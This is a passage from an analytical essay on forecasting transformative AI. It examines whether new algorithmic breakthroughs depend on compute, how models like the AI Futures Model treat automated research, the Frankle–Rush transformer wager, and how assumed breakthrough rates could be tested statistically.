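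Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100s, far more than almost anyone had a few years ago. Barnett's trend is consistent with this reply, but it can't show that the smaller experiments of the past would no longer work.

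A better argument that breakthroughs need compute is that some ideas work only on models that are already good. Ho's review suggests that training on human ratings and training for reasoning would both have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." In both cases, researchers may have the idea early but can't tell whether it is a breakthrough until there is enough compute to test it on a larger model.

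The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a reason why the historical pattern may be a poor guide to how much a slowdown in compute growth would reduce the rate of breakthroughs. Companies had no incentive to look for methods that their machines couldn't run, and they couldn't have tested them anyway. As compute grew, they looked for methods that would make good use of more of it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

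### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which X consists only of experimental compute. They combined it with OpenAI's projection of its spending to 2030, which keeps compute close to its earlier trend until about 2028. They assumed that growth after 2030 would stay at the rate projected for 2029 to 2030.

In this forecast, AI agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete such tasks 80 per cent of the time arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The second delay is longer because higher reliability takes longer to reach, so more of the progress happens after compute has slowed. Transformative AI might be harder to reach than either milestone, in which case it would be delayed further.

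As a check, the team compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which differ in training compute but use nearly the same methods. The length of tasks the models could complete rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, with some levelling off among the largest models. This supports the forecasting model's link between compute and capability when methods stay the same. It doesn't test the assumption that matters most here, that experimental compute drives the discovery of better methods. The number of researchers and the amount of compute both grew quickly over the same years, and an attempt to estimate how well one can replace the other was inconclusive.

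Compute growth will almost certainly slow well before 2100. If a company spent $100 billion a year on compute and tripled that amount annually, its spending would exceed the current output of the world economy in under seven years. Epoch AI, in a newsletter post on compute scaling, expects construction delays to slow growth before spending reaches that limit. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new factory for advanced chips takes four to five.

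Investors also prefer to see whether one stage pays off before they fund the next, so longer construction times delay each decision. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing equipment when the post appeared, and that total was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive in about 2030, or about 2035 with the extra lead times.

The post predicted that the slowdown would begin soon, and so far that looks premature. A 2026 estimate has the world's stock of AI chips growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. But the argument about lead times applies mainly to much larger projects than today's, and there are other obstacles. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. However, xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, which shows that a determined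 company can cut lead times drastically.

A slowdown in compute growth would affect both terms of D = max(B, T′), the later of the year of discovery (B) and the year in which compute is sufficient (T′). It would delay T′ directly, and it would delay B to the extent that researchers need compute for experiments. If compute grows by a factor of 3.6 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, algorithms account for 46 per cent of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. But a forecaster estimating the effect of a chip shortage can't assume that this algorithmic progress would continue.

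### How the AI Futures Model represents AI researchers

*AI Futures Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, is the most detailed public attempt to include AI systems that do research in a forecast. It divides research into coding, which turns ideas into experiments, and research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn the right things from them.

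The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizon to a guess at the horizon the job requires. It adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, and for the help AI already gives researchers. In the second stage, AI systems acquire research taste until one matches the best human researcher and people are no longer needed. The third stage covers what the AI researchers do next.

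Faster coding helps less and less, because the company runs out of compute for the experiments its coders can set up. Research taste then matters more, because a researcher with better judgement learns more from each experiment. The model therefore compares how quickly taste improves with how quickly ideas get harder to find. In 38 per cent of its simulations, improvements in taste alone make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. With the group's median settings they don't, and each doubling takes 20 per cent longer than the one before.

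The group's earlier model left out diminishing returns and experimental compute. Correcting these and other problems moved its forecast for full automation of coding three to five years later. About two years of the shift came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before then, and about one from including experimental compute. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, has since moved his median forecast earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again.

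The model has no separate term for breakthroughs. Kokotajlo wonders whether it should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope of the trend. He considers continual learning and data efficiency the most plausible limits of present methods, but he isn't sure either is needed to automate most AI research. He expects paradigm shifts soon after AI has automated most of it.

So he expects automation to come before the missing ideas. Anyone who thinks today's architectures can't invent their successor will reject this order. The model can't settle the disagreement, because it measures research taste by how well AI chooses the kinds of experiments researchers already run.

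### Is AI speeding up research enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026, tries to measure how close AI research is to accelerating itself. The condition is

ρ × a × b > 1

where a is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and b is the number of points gained when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one. The paper takes ρ as 1 and b as 6.5, which means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 15 per cent.

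The paper estimates the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Fourfold growth in productivity over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold.

Anthropic's fourfold figure is self-reported, and the paper thinks it is probably too high. METR's survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per point. The threshold at which research starts to accelerate itself is also uncertain. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while effort triples, ρ is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent. Anthropic's figure would then be above the threshold and METR's still below it. The paper's conclusion that research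 is not yet accelerating itself is reasonable, but it depends on distrusting Anthropic's survey or accepting the slower estimate of algorithmic progress. The paper also expects the benefit per point to be rising.

Other signs of rapid change come from the laboratories' own reports. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures measure activity, and more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. The Epoch Capabilities Index was still close to its earlier trend in June 2026, so the extra activity had not yet made capability rise visibly faster, although it may have kept progress from slowing.

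### Better tests of old ideas, or new ideas?

All these figures combine incremental improvement with the search for a new paradigm. An AI that tries a thousand settings overnight speeds up incremental improvement, but it might not help find a new paradigm at all.

The evidence on incremental work is fairly good. Company reports collected in the same paper show AI systems beating people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve optimisation problems, though the systems still do badly at complicated debugging. METR measured how far agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that volunteers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1 per cent improvement by human contributors cost roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but had almost stopped finding any by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This suggests that the agents ran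 out of easy improvements, though the measurement comes from a single run.

Even a large gain of this sort may not last. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a thousand times more efficient would make training as a whole just under twice as efficient, because the other process would still use as much compute as before. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls such an episode a growth spurt. It predicts that AI will help most where testing a change takes little compute, as with software that runs a finished model, and less with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test. The transformer, the largest algorithmic gain on record, was such an architecture.

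There is much less evidence about discovery. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while its 2025 models did so half the time. In a 2025 study by Chenglei Si and colleagues, reviewers rated AI-written research ideas more highly than those written by people. A 2026 study of four autonomous research attempts found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. Choosing good next steps and proposing ideas that experts like are both part of discovery, but none of these results shows an AI finding a method as important as the transformer. A promising proposal may still fail when somebody tries it.

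Forethought is more optimistic about discovery. It argues that a learning method can work across tasks even when a trained network doesn't. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the program AlphaZero can master either game by playing against itself. Even if AI systems doing research inside a data centre tested only on digital tasks, they might therefore find a method that learns from as little data as a person does, and that method would probably work on other tasks too. If so, automated research would supply the ability that Sutskever finds missing.

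The same essay describes an obstacle, which it calls the paradigm tax. Today's models are good at AI research partly because they were trained on millions of human-written pages about transformers. Nobody will have written such pages about a method that an AI has just invented, and a model that needs many examples to learn will be worse at using it. Companies could have AI write the missing material, which would take resources, or they could avoid unfamiliar methods and search a narrower range of ideas.

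Forethought thinks this tax would slow progress without stopping it from accelerating, because the tax would be about the same for each new paradigm. It would be surprised if data problems of all kinds more than doubled the time an explosion takes. That seems right if AI researchers can already find new paradigms at a useful rate. The argument is less convincing for the first new paradigm, because the models that have to find it are the ones that learn worst from few examples. In the short run, the tax gives companies a reason to use AI mainly to improve what they already have.

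### Why a constant rate fails

If discovery depends on growth in the number of researchers and the amount of compute, the rate of breakthroughs should fall when that growth slows. The rate could rise far above any on record if AI systems can make discoveries, and either change could follow the other.

With four breakthroughs still needed and a constant rate of one every 20 years, the chance of making all four by 2100 was 51 per cent. If spending on compute stops growing at the end of 2034, compute will grow only as hardware gets cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year on Barnett's figure. On a log scale, that is about a fifth of recent growth in training compute. If the breakthrough rate also falls to a fifth, the chance drops to 2 per cent. If AI researchers instead make breakthroughs ten times as frequent from the end of 2034, the chance rises to over 99 per cent, and the fourth probably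 arrives by about 2041.

A forecaster who considers these two futures equally likely gets a probability of 51 per cent by 2100, the same as with a constant rate. By the end of 2050, however, the forecaster gets 49 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at a constant rate. If AI speeds up only incremental work, the faster future no longer applies, though T′ would still come sooner.

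## How can an assumed breakthrough rate be tested?

Counting future breakthroughs is the obvious way to test an assumed breakthrough rate, but they are so rare that even ten years of counting gives only modest evidence.

Suppose one forecaster expects a breakthrough every 5 years on average, and another expects one every 20. Over ten years the first expects m = 2 breakthroughs and the second expects m = 0.5. If breakthroughs follow a Poisson process, the probability of seeing exactly k of them is

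P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) / k!

The two rates can be compared by dividing the probability of the observed number of breakthroughs under one rate by its probability under the other. If no breakthrough comes, the ratio is e^(−0.5) / e^(−2), or 0.607 / 0.135, which favours the slower rate by about 4.5 to 1. If two come, dividing the other way gives 0.271 / 0.076, which favours the faster rate by about 3.6 to 1.

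| Breakthroughs in ten years | Probability at one every 5 years | Probability at one every 20 years | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | 60.7% | Slower, 4.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 27.1% | 30.3% | Slower, 1.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 27.1% | 7.6% | Faster, 3.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 18.0% | 1.3% | Faster, 14 to 1 |

Ratios of this size can mislead. Even if the faster rate is correct, there is a 41 per cent chance of seeing one breakthrough or none, which would favour the slower rate. Evidence of 20 to 1 for the slower rate would require twenty years without a breakthrough. Rates that are closer together are harder to distinguish. A decade without a breakthrough favours a rate of one every 25 years over one every 15 by only 1.3 to 1.

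Counting breakthroughs for a decade can still change a forecast substantially. Someone who thinks four breakthroughs are missing, and who considers the two rates equally likely at the end of 2026, would put the chance of getting all four by 2100 at about 75 per cent. That chance would fall to 51 per cent after ten years with no breakthrough and rise to 96 per cent after ten years with two.

### Deciding what counts

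All of this assumes that people agree on the count. Alexander's list has three landmarks in the past ten years: the transformer, chatbots trained on human ratings, and reasoning models. Three in ten years favours the faster rate by 14 to 1. Someone who counts only new architectures gets one, which slightly favours the slower rate. (Neither figure is a fair test, since forecasters took their rates from lists like this one.)

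A useful rule therefore has to be set before the events it will be applied to, and it has to state the scale at which gains are measured. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting on a new architecture that will be as big a gain "as transformers were over LSTMs." Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain was about 8-fold in small experiments and 352-fold at the scale of 2023, so by Altman's standard a method that gave a 50-fold gain would pass or fail depending on the size of the training run.

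Under one workable rule, a method would count as a breakthrough if it cuts the training compute needed for a fixed set of benchmark scores at least tenfold, at a stated compute budget, and a second laboratory has reproduced the result. The rule would need a separate clause for methods that solve problems the old method can't solve with any feasible amount of compute, because no finite compute-equivalent gain describes them. Judging would also have to wait until breakthroughs have been recognized, so if recognition takes five years, a ten-year test takes fifteen. Secrecy is harder to deal with, since a company may use a new method for years before anyone outside can count it.

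### The Frankle–Rush wager

Two researchers have made a public bet on a question of this kind. Jonathan Frankle, then at Harvard and later chief AI scientist at the software company Databricks, bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech bet against him. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* market lets people trade on the same proposition with play money.

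Rush explained his side of the bet in an October 2022 interview with Potts (2022), *Podcast episode*. He had become interested in S4, a state space model, which reads a sequence while carrying a compressed memory forward, somewhat as an LSTM does. He hoped that researchers with a small budget could still develop something radically different, but he added, "I think I'm going to lose this bet." Training a very large model requires planning years ahead, so companies avoid risky changes. Chip makers also design for the architecture that already works, which makes alternatives even less attractive. Frankle still stood by the bet in a later interview, according to an online summary by TubeGraph. He thought it would be "ahistorical" for something to suddenly surpass the transformer, because the field moves in leaps followed by long periods of consolidation.

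The wager ends in less than three months. In April 2026, traders on Manifold gave Frankle's side a 64 per cent chance. In November 2025, the forecast on a parallel Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024), was 98 per cent, based on only 19 forecasters. New evidence in the five months between may explain some of the gap, but the two groups may also have interpreted "transformer" differently.

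Hybrids are difficult to classify because the wager's proposition doesn't define "Transformer-like." These models combine the transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers that carry a memory forward. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* lists several recent open hybrids, including Qwen 3.5, Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4. A trader on Manifold asked about mixture-of-experts models and complained that the linked page had no details. Another trader relayed Rush's answer that such a model is a transformer as long as its experts are. When Potts asked about diffusion models, which generate output by gradually removing noise, Rush said he would have to talk to Frankle about those built mostly from transformer blocks.

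Neither answer settles how to classify a model in which most layers are recurrent and the rest use attention. "Transformer-like" seems loose enough to include it, and on that reading Frankle will almost certainly win. On a stricter reading, the result could depend on designs that the leading companies keep secret. The Interconnects article gives about a 50% chance that at least one of the three frontier developers uses recurrent layers, and calls this a "total guess."

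The problem remains even when a market defines "transformer". Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts a model as a transformer if it relates different parts of the input mainly through attention layers, including "linear attention". Several of the new hybrids use a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which Interconnects calls a recurrent layer and other researchers describe as a form of linear attention. The same model could therefore count as a transformer or not, depending on which description the judge accepts.

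Even an undisputed result would be only weak evidence about the breakthrough rate, because just over four years separate Rush's interview from the deadline. If the two candidate rates are one architecture capable of displacing the transformer every 5 years and one every 20 years, a win for Frankle favours the slower rate by 1.9 to 1, and a win for Rush favours the faster by about 3 to 1. Rush also described the wager as partly about the sociology of science. A better architecture might already exist that no large company has risked a training run on.

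### Old and new methods at equal compute

Controlled training comes closer to testing the methods themselves. Researchers train an old and a new architecture on the same data at several compute budgets and check whether the performance gap grows with compute. The comparison of LSTMs and transformers used this method, but only at very small scale.

Olmo Hybrid extends the approach to a more useful size, 7 billion parameters. The model, built by the research institute Ai2, differs from the earlier Olmo 3 almost only in architecture. According to Interconnects, whose author worked on the model, the hybrid was about twice as efficient to train. In smaller experiments, a hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each attention layer did best, followed by a purely recurrent model and then the standard transformer. Hybrids that used a different recurrent layer, Mamba2, did worse than the transformer.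 These gaps persisted as the models grew.

A steady twofold gain is an incremental improvement, equal to about three and a half months of growth if effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year. But the team also argues that a hybrid can learn some formal problems, related to working out what a piece of code does, that neither a transformer nor a Gated DeltaNet model can express. This is closer to what the new-paradigm view predicts. It remains unclear whether transformative AI depends on solving such problems, or whether a transformer can get around them by writing out its intermediate steps.

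The average error can also hide where a new method helps. Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, start from the theory that recurrent layers make up for the transformer's weakness at state tracking, the ability to follow how a situation changes step by step. Ai2 found that Olmo Hybrid's advantage was largest on words that carry meaning and on words that require following the text, such as a pronoun that could refer to several people. The advantage almost disappeared where the text repeated an earlier phrase word for word. A test of a claimed breakthrough should therefore measure the ability that the old method supposedly lacks.

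Even at equal compute, a new method can also look worse than it is because nobody has yet built the tools for it. When the Olmo team applied the later training steps they had developed for Olmo 3 to the hybrid, it gained knowledge but got worse at extended reasoning. Their best guess is that the hybrid needs different training examples. The software for running hybrids was also so immature that reinforcement learning took more compute than it did for the ordinary transformer. Rush made a related point in 2022, saying it would be a coincidence if the architecture that runs fastest on today's chips were also the cleverest.

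Small experiments can also make a method look more promising than it is. Mamba and Striped Hyena attracted great interest in December 2023, but models of that generation "fell over a bit when scaled up," according to the Interconnects article. Counting them as breakthroughs based on their early results would have been premature.

The most informative experiment would cover a wide range of budgets and tune both methods equally. If a new architecture's advantage grew with compute as fast as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would grow 3.6-fold over a hundredfold range of budgets, a change that careful researchers could detect well below frontier scale. Repeated failures to find such an advantage would support the scaling view, though only for the methods people had tried.

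### Breaks in trends and a slowdown in compute

Forecasters can also watch for sudden jumps in what AI systems can do. They would have to state the trend, the expected scatter around it and the size of a qualifying jump before the next results come in, because they can always find an apparent break in the trend afterwards. The jump should also appear on many benchmarks at once, since Erdil and Sevilla's data suggest that unusually large gains on a single benchmark occasionally happen anyway.

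The number of breakthroughs counted also depends on the unit used to measure jumps. The jump that came with reasoning models equaled nine months of progress at the earlier pace. At the later pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same jump would equal four months, and the uncertainty in individual scores could easily hide it. A rule that measures jumps in years of progress therefore gets stricter as progress speeds up, and fewer breakthroughs would meet it even if researchers made just as many.

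A break in the trend is evidence that progress is lumpy, but the absence of a break is weaker evidence that progress is smooth, because an improvement whose value grows with compute can appear gradually in the record. Neither result shows whether another breakthrough is needed. A long plateau would lower the probability that present methods are enough, provided developers kept adding compute and data throughout. A recovery after a new method arrived would lower it further.

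A slowdown in compute growth, which has not yet happened, would test whether discovery depends on compute. But if breakthroughs fell from one every 5 years to one every 10, a decade without a breakthrough would favour the lower rate by only 2.7 to 1. Counting smaller improvements would provide stronger evidence much sooner. If researchers normally find twenty useful ones a year but find only ten in a year after the slowdown, that year would favour a halved rate over an unchanged one by about 21 to 1. However, small improvements may depend on compute differently from new paradigms.

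Other things would also change during a slowdown. Companies might hire fewer researchers or move existing ones to work on saving compute, and AI systems might be doing more of the research. Comparing laboratories would help to separate these causes. For example, the United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and two of the hybrid families that Interconnects lists, Qwen and Kimi, come from Chinese companies. That fits the idea that scarcity pushes people towards new designs, but Nvidia also builds hybrids and is not short of chips.

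The table shows what to expect under each assumption. The third, that discovery needs compute, is compatible with either of the other two.

| Test | Scaling view | New-paradigm view | Breakthrough rate that depends on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count under a fixed rule | Transformative AI can arrive with no new paradigm on the count | At least one new paradigm comes first | The count falls after growth in experimental compute slows |
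| Equal-compute training | Rivals mostly save a constant factor, and present methods keep improving | A rival gains more as compute grows, or solves what present methods can't at any tested budget | New advantages tend to appear first where researchers can run large experiments |
| Capability trend | It continues while effective compute grows | It levels off despite more compute, then rises after a new method | It bends down after compute growth slows, possibly with a delay |
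| Compute slowdown | Capability grows more slowly, even if methods improve as before | The missing discovery comes no later, if ideas are the limit | Both discovery and scaling take longer |
| Transformer wager | A transformer-like model probably leads | Either result is possible by 2027 | No clear prediction |

### How forecasters have defended their assumptions

Since none of these tests has given a clear answer, forecasters have had to defend their assumptions by argument. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish predictions that AI will come from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, from predictions that it needs new insights. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Even video games, which take much creative work, usually come out reasonably close to the planned date. Insights are harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom predict when somebody will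 prove the Riemann hypothesis, even though they know exactly what the proof must establish, and nobody can state the missing insight for AI that precisely.

They accept a forecast based on grind only if its author has shown that grind is enough, so they don't conclude that such forecasts are better. They found this step often missing from predictions based on Moore's law. The same objection applies to a forecast that only multiplies compute by algorithmic progress. They also say that needing an insight is less of a handicap if several different insights could each lead to AI on their own, because some success would then be more likely. But they ask for good grounds before anyone assumes that several such insights exist.

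Armstrong and Sotala also propose checking a model that extrapolates from history by imagining that events the model ignores had gone slightly differently and asking whether it would still hold. A breakthrough rate drawn from a short list does badly on this check. If neither the Google team nor anyone else had found the transformer by now, the 19-year average interval from Alexander's shorter list would be 25 years.

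Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions of AI were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, was a mistake. It was based on 95 dated predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so Moravec and Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title. By then, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) had repeated the finding in a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*.

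In Armstrong's corrected figures, 54 per cent of predictions by researchers working specifically on AGI put it 10 to 25 years away, compared with 27 per cent of predictions by other AI researchers. This could mean that people who expect AGI soon choose to work on it. The samples are small, and the figures don't measure how accurate either group was.

When panels forecast nearer events, their accuracy can be checked. In 2021 the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict results on four benchmarks a year ahead. They expected the best model to solve about 13 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems, and it solved 50 per cent. But progress on resisting deliberately altered images was slower than they expected. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the probability that AI would reach gold-medal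 level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The median expert said 8.6 per cent, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) said 2.3 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025.

These misses are a reason to distrust panels that expect slow progress, at least in mathematics. But they don't show whether the forecasters expected too few new methods or underestimated how far known methods would go with more compute and better data.

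Forecasts of AGI itself have no such record yet. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys, so a large revision may have been reasonable. But the revision suggests that the earlier answers did not rest on a stable estimate of how many discoveries were missing.

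### Distributions in place of single values

A forecaster who can't defend a single breakthrough rate can still show how the result depends on it. With four missing breakthroughs, as before, and a rate of one every 10 years, the chance of finding all four by 2100 is 94 per cent. If the rate is equally likely to be one every 5 years or one every 20, that chance falls to 75 per cent, but the chance of finding all four by the end of 2040 rises from 5 per cent to 16 per cent. Using a single value in the middle of the range therefore understates the chance of both early and very late dates.

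The forecast also needs a distribution for the number of missing breakthroughs, and it needs to account for any link between that number and the breakthrough rate. If a forecaster thinks a high count usually reflects a loose definition of a breakthrough, high counts should go with high rates. Drawing the two independently could combine many small discoveries with the slower rate of large ones, which would make the forecast date too late.

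Sarma and colleagues recommend publishing sensitivity analyses of influential models, having independent people challenge the models' assumptions, and comparing their predictions with events. The last step matters most, because distributions can be just as poorly chosen as single values. Such a comparison showed that the algorithmic growth rate in Bio Anchors was too low, decades before anyone could check its forecast date.

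They also want more conditional forecasts, which would suit the breakthrough rate well. A panel could predict how many methods will meet a published rule by 2031 if training compute keeps growing threefold a year, and how many if growth falls below twofold. Only one prediction would be scored, but the gap between the two would record, before the slowdown comes, how strongly each forecaster thinks discovery depends on compute.
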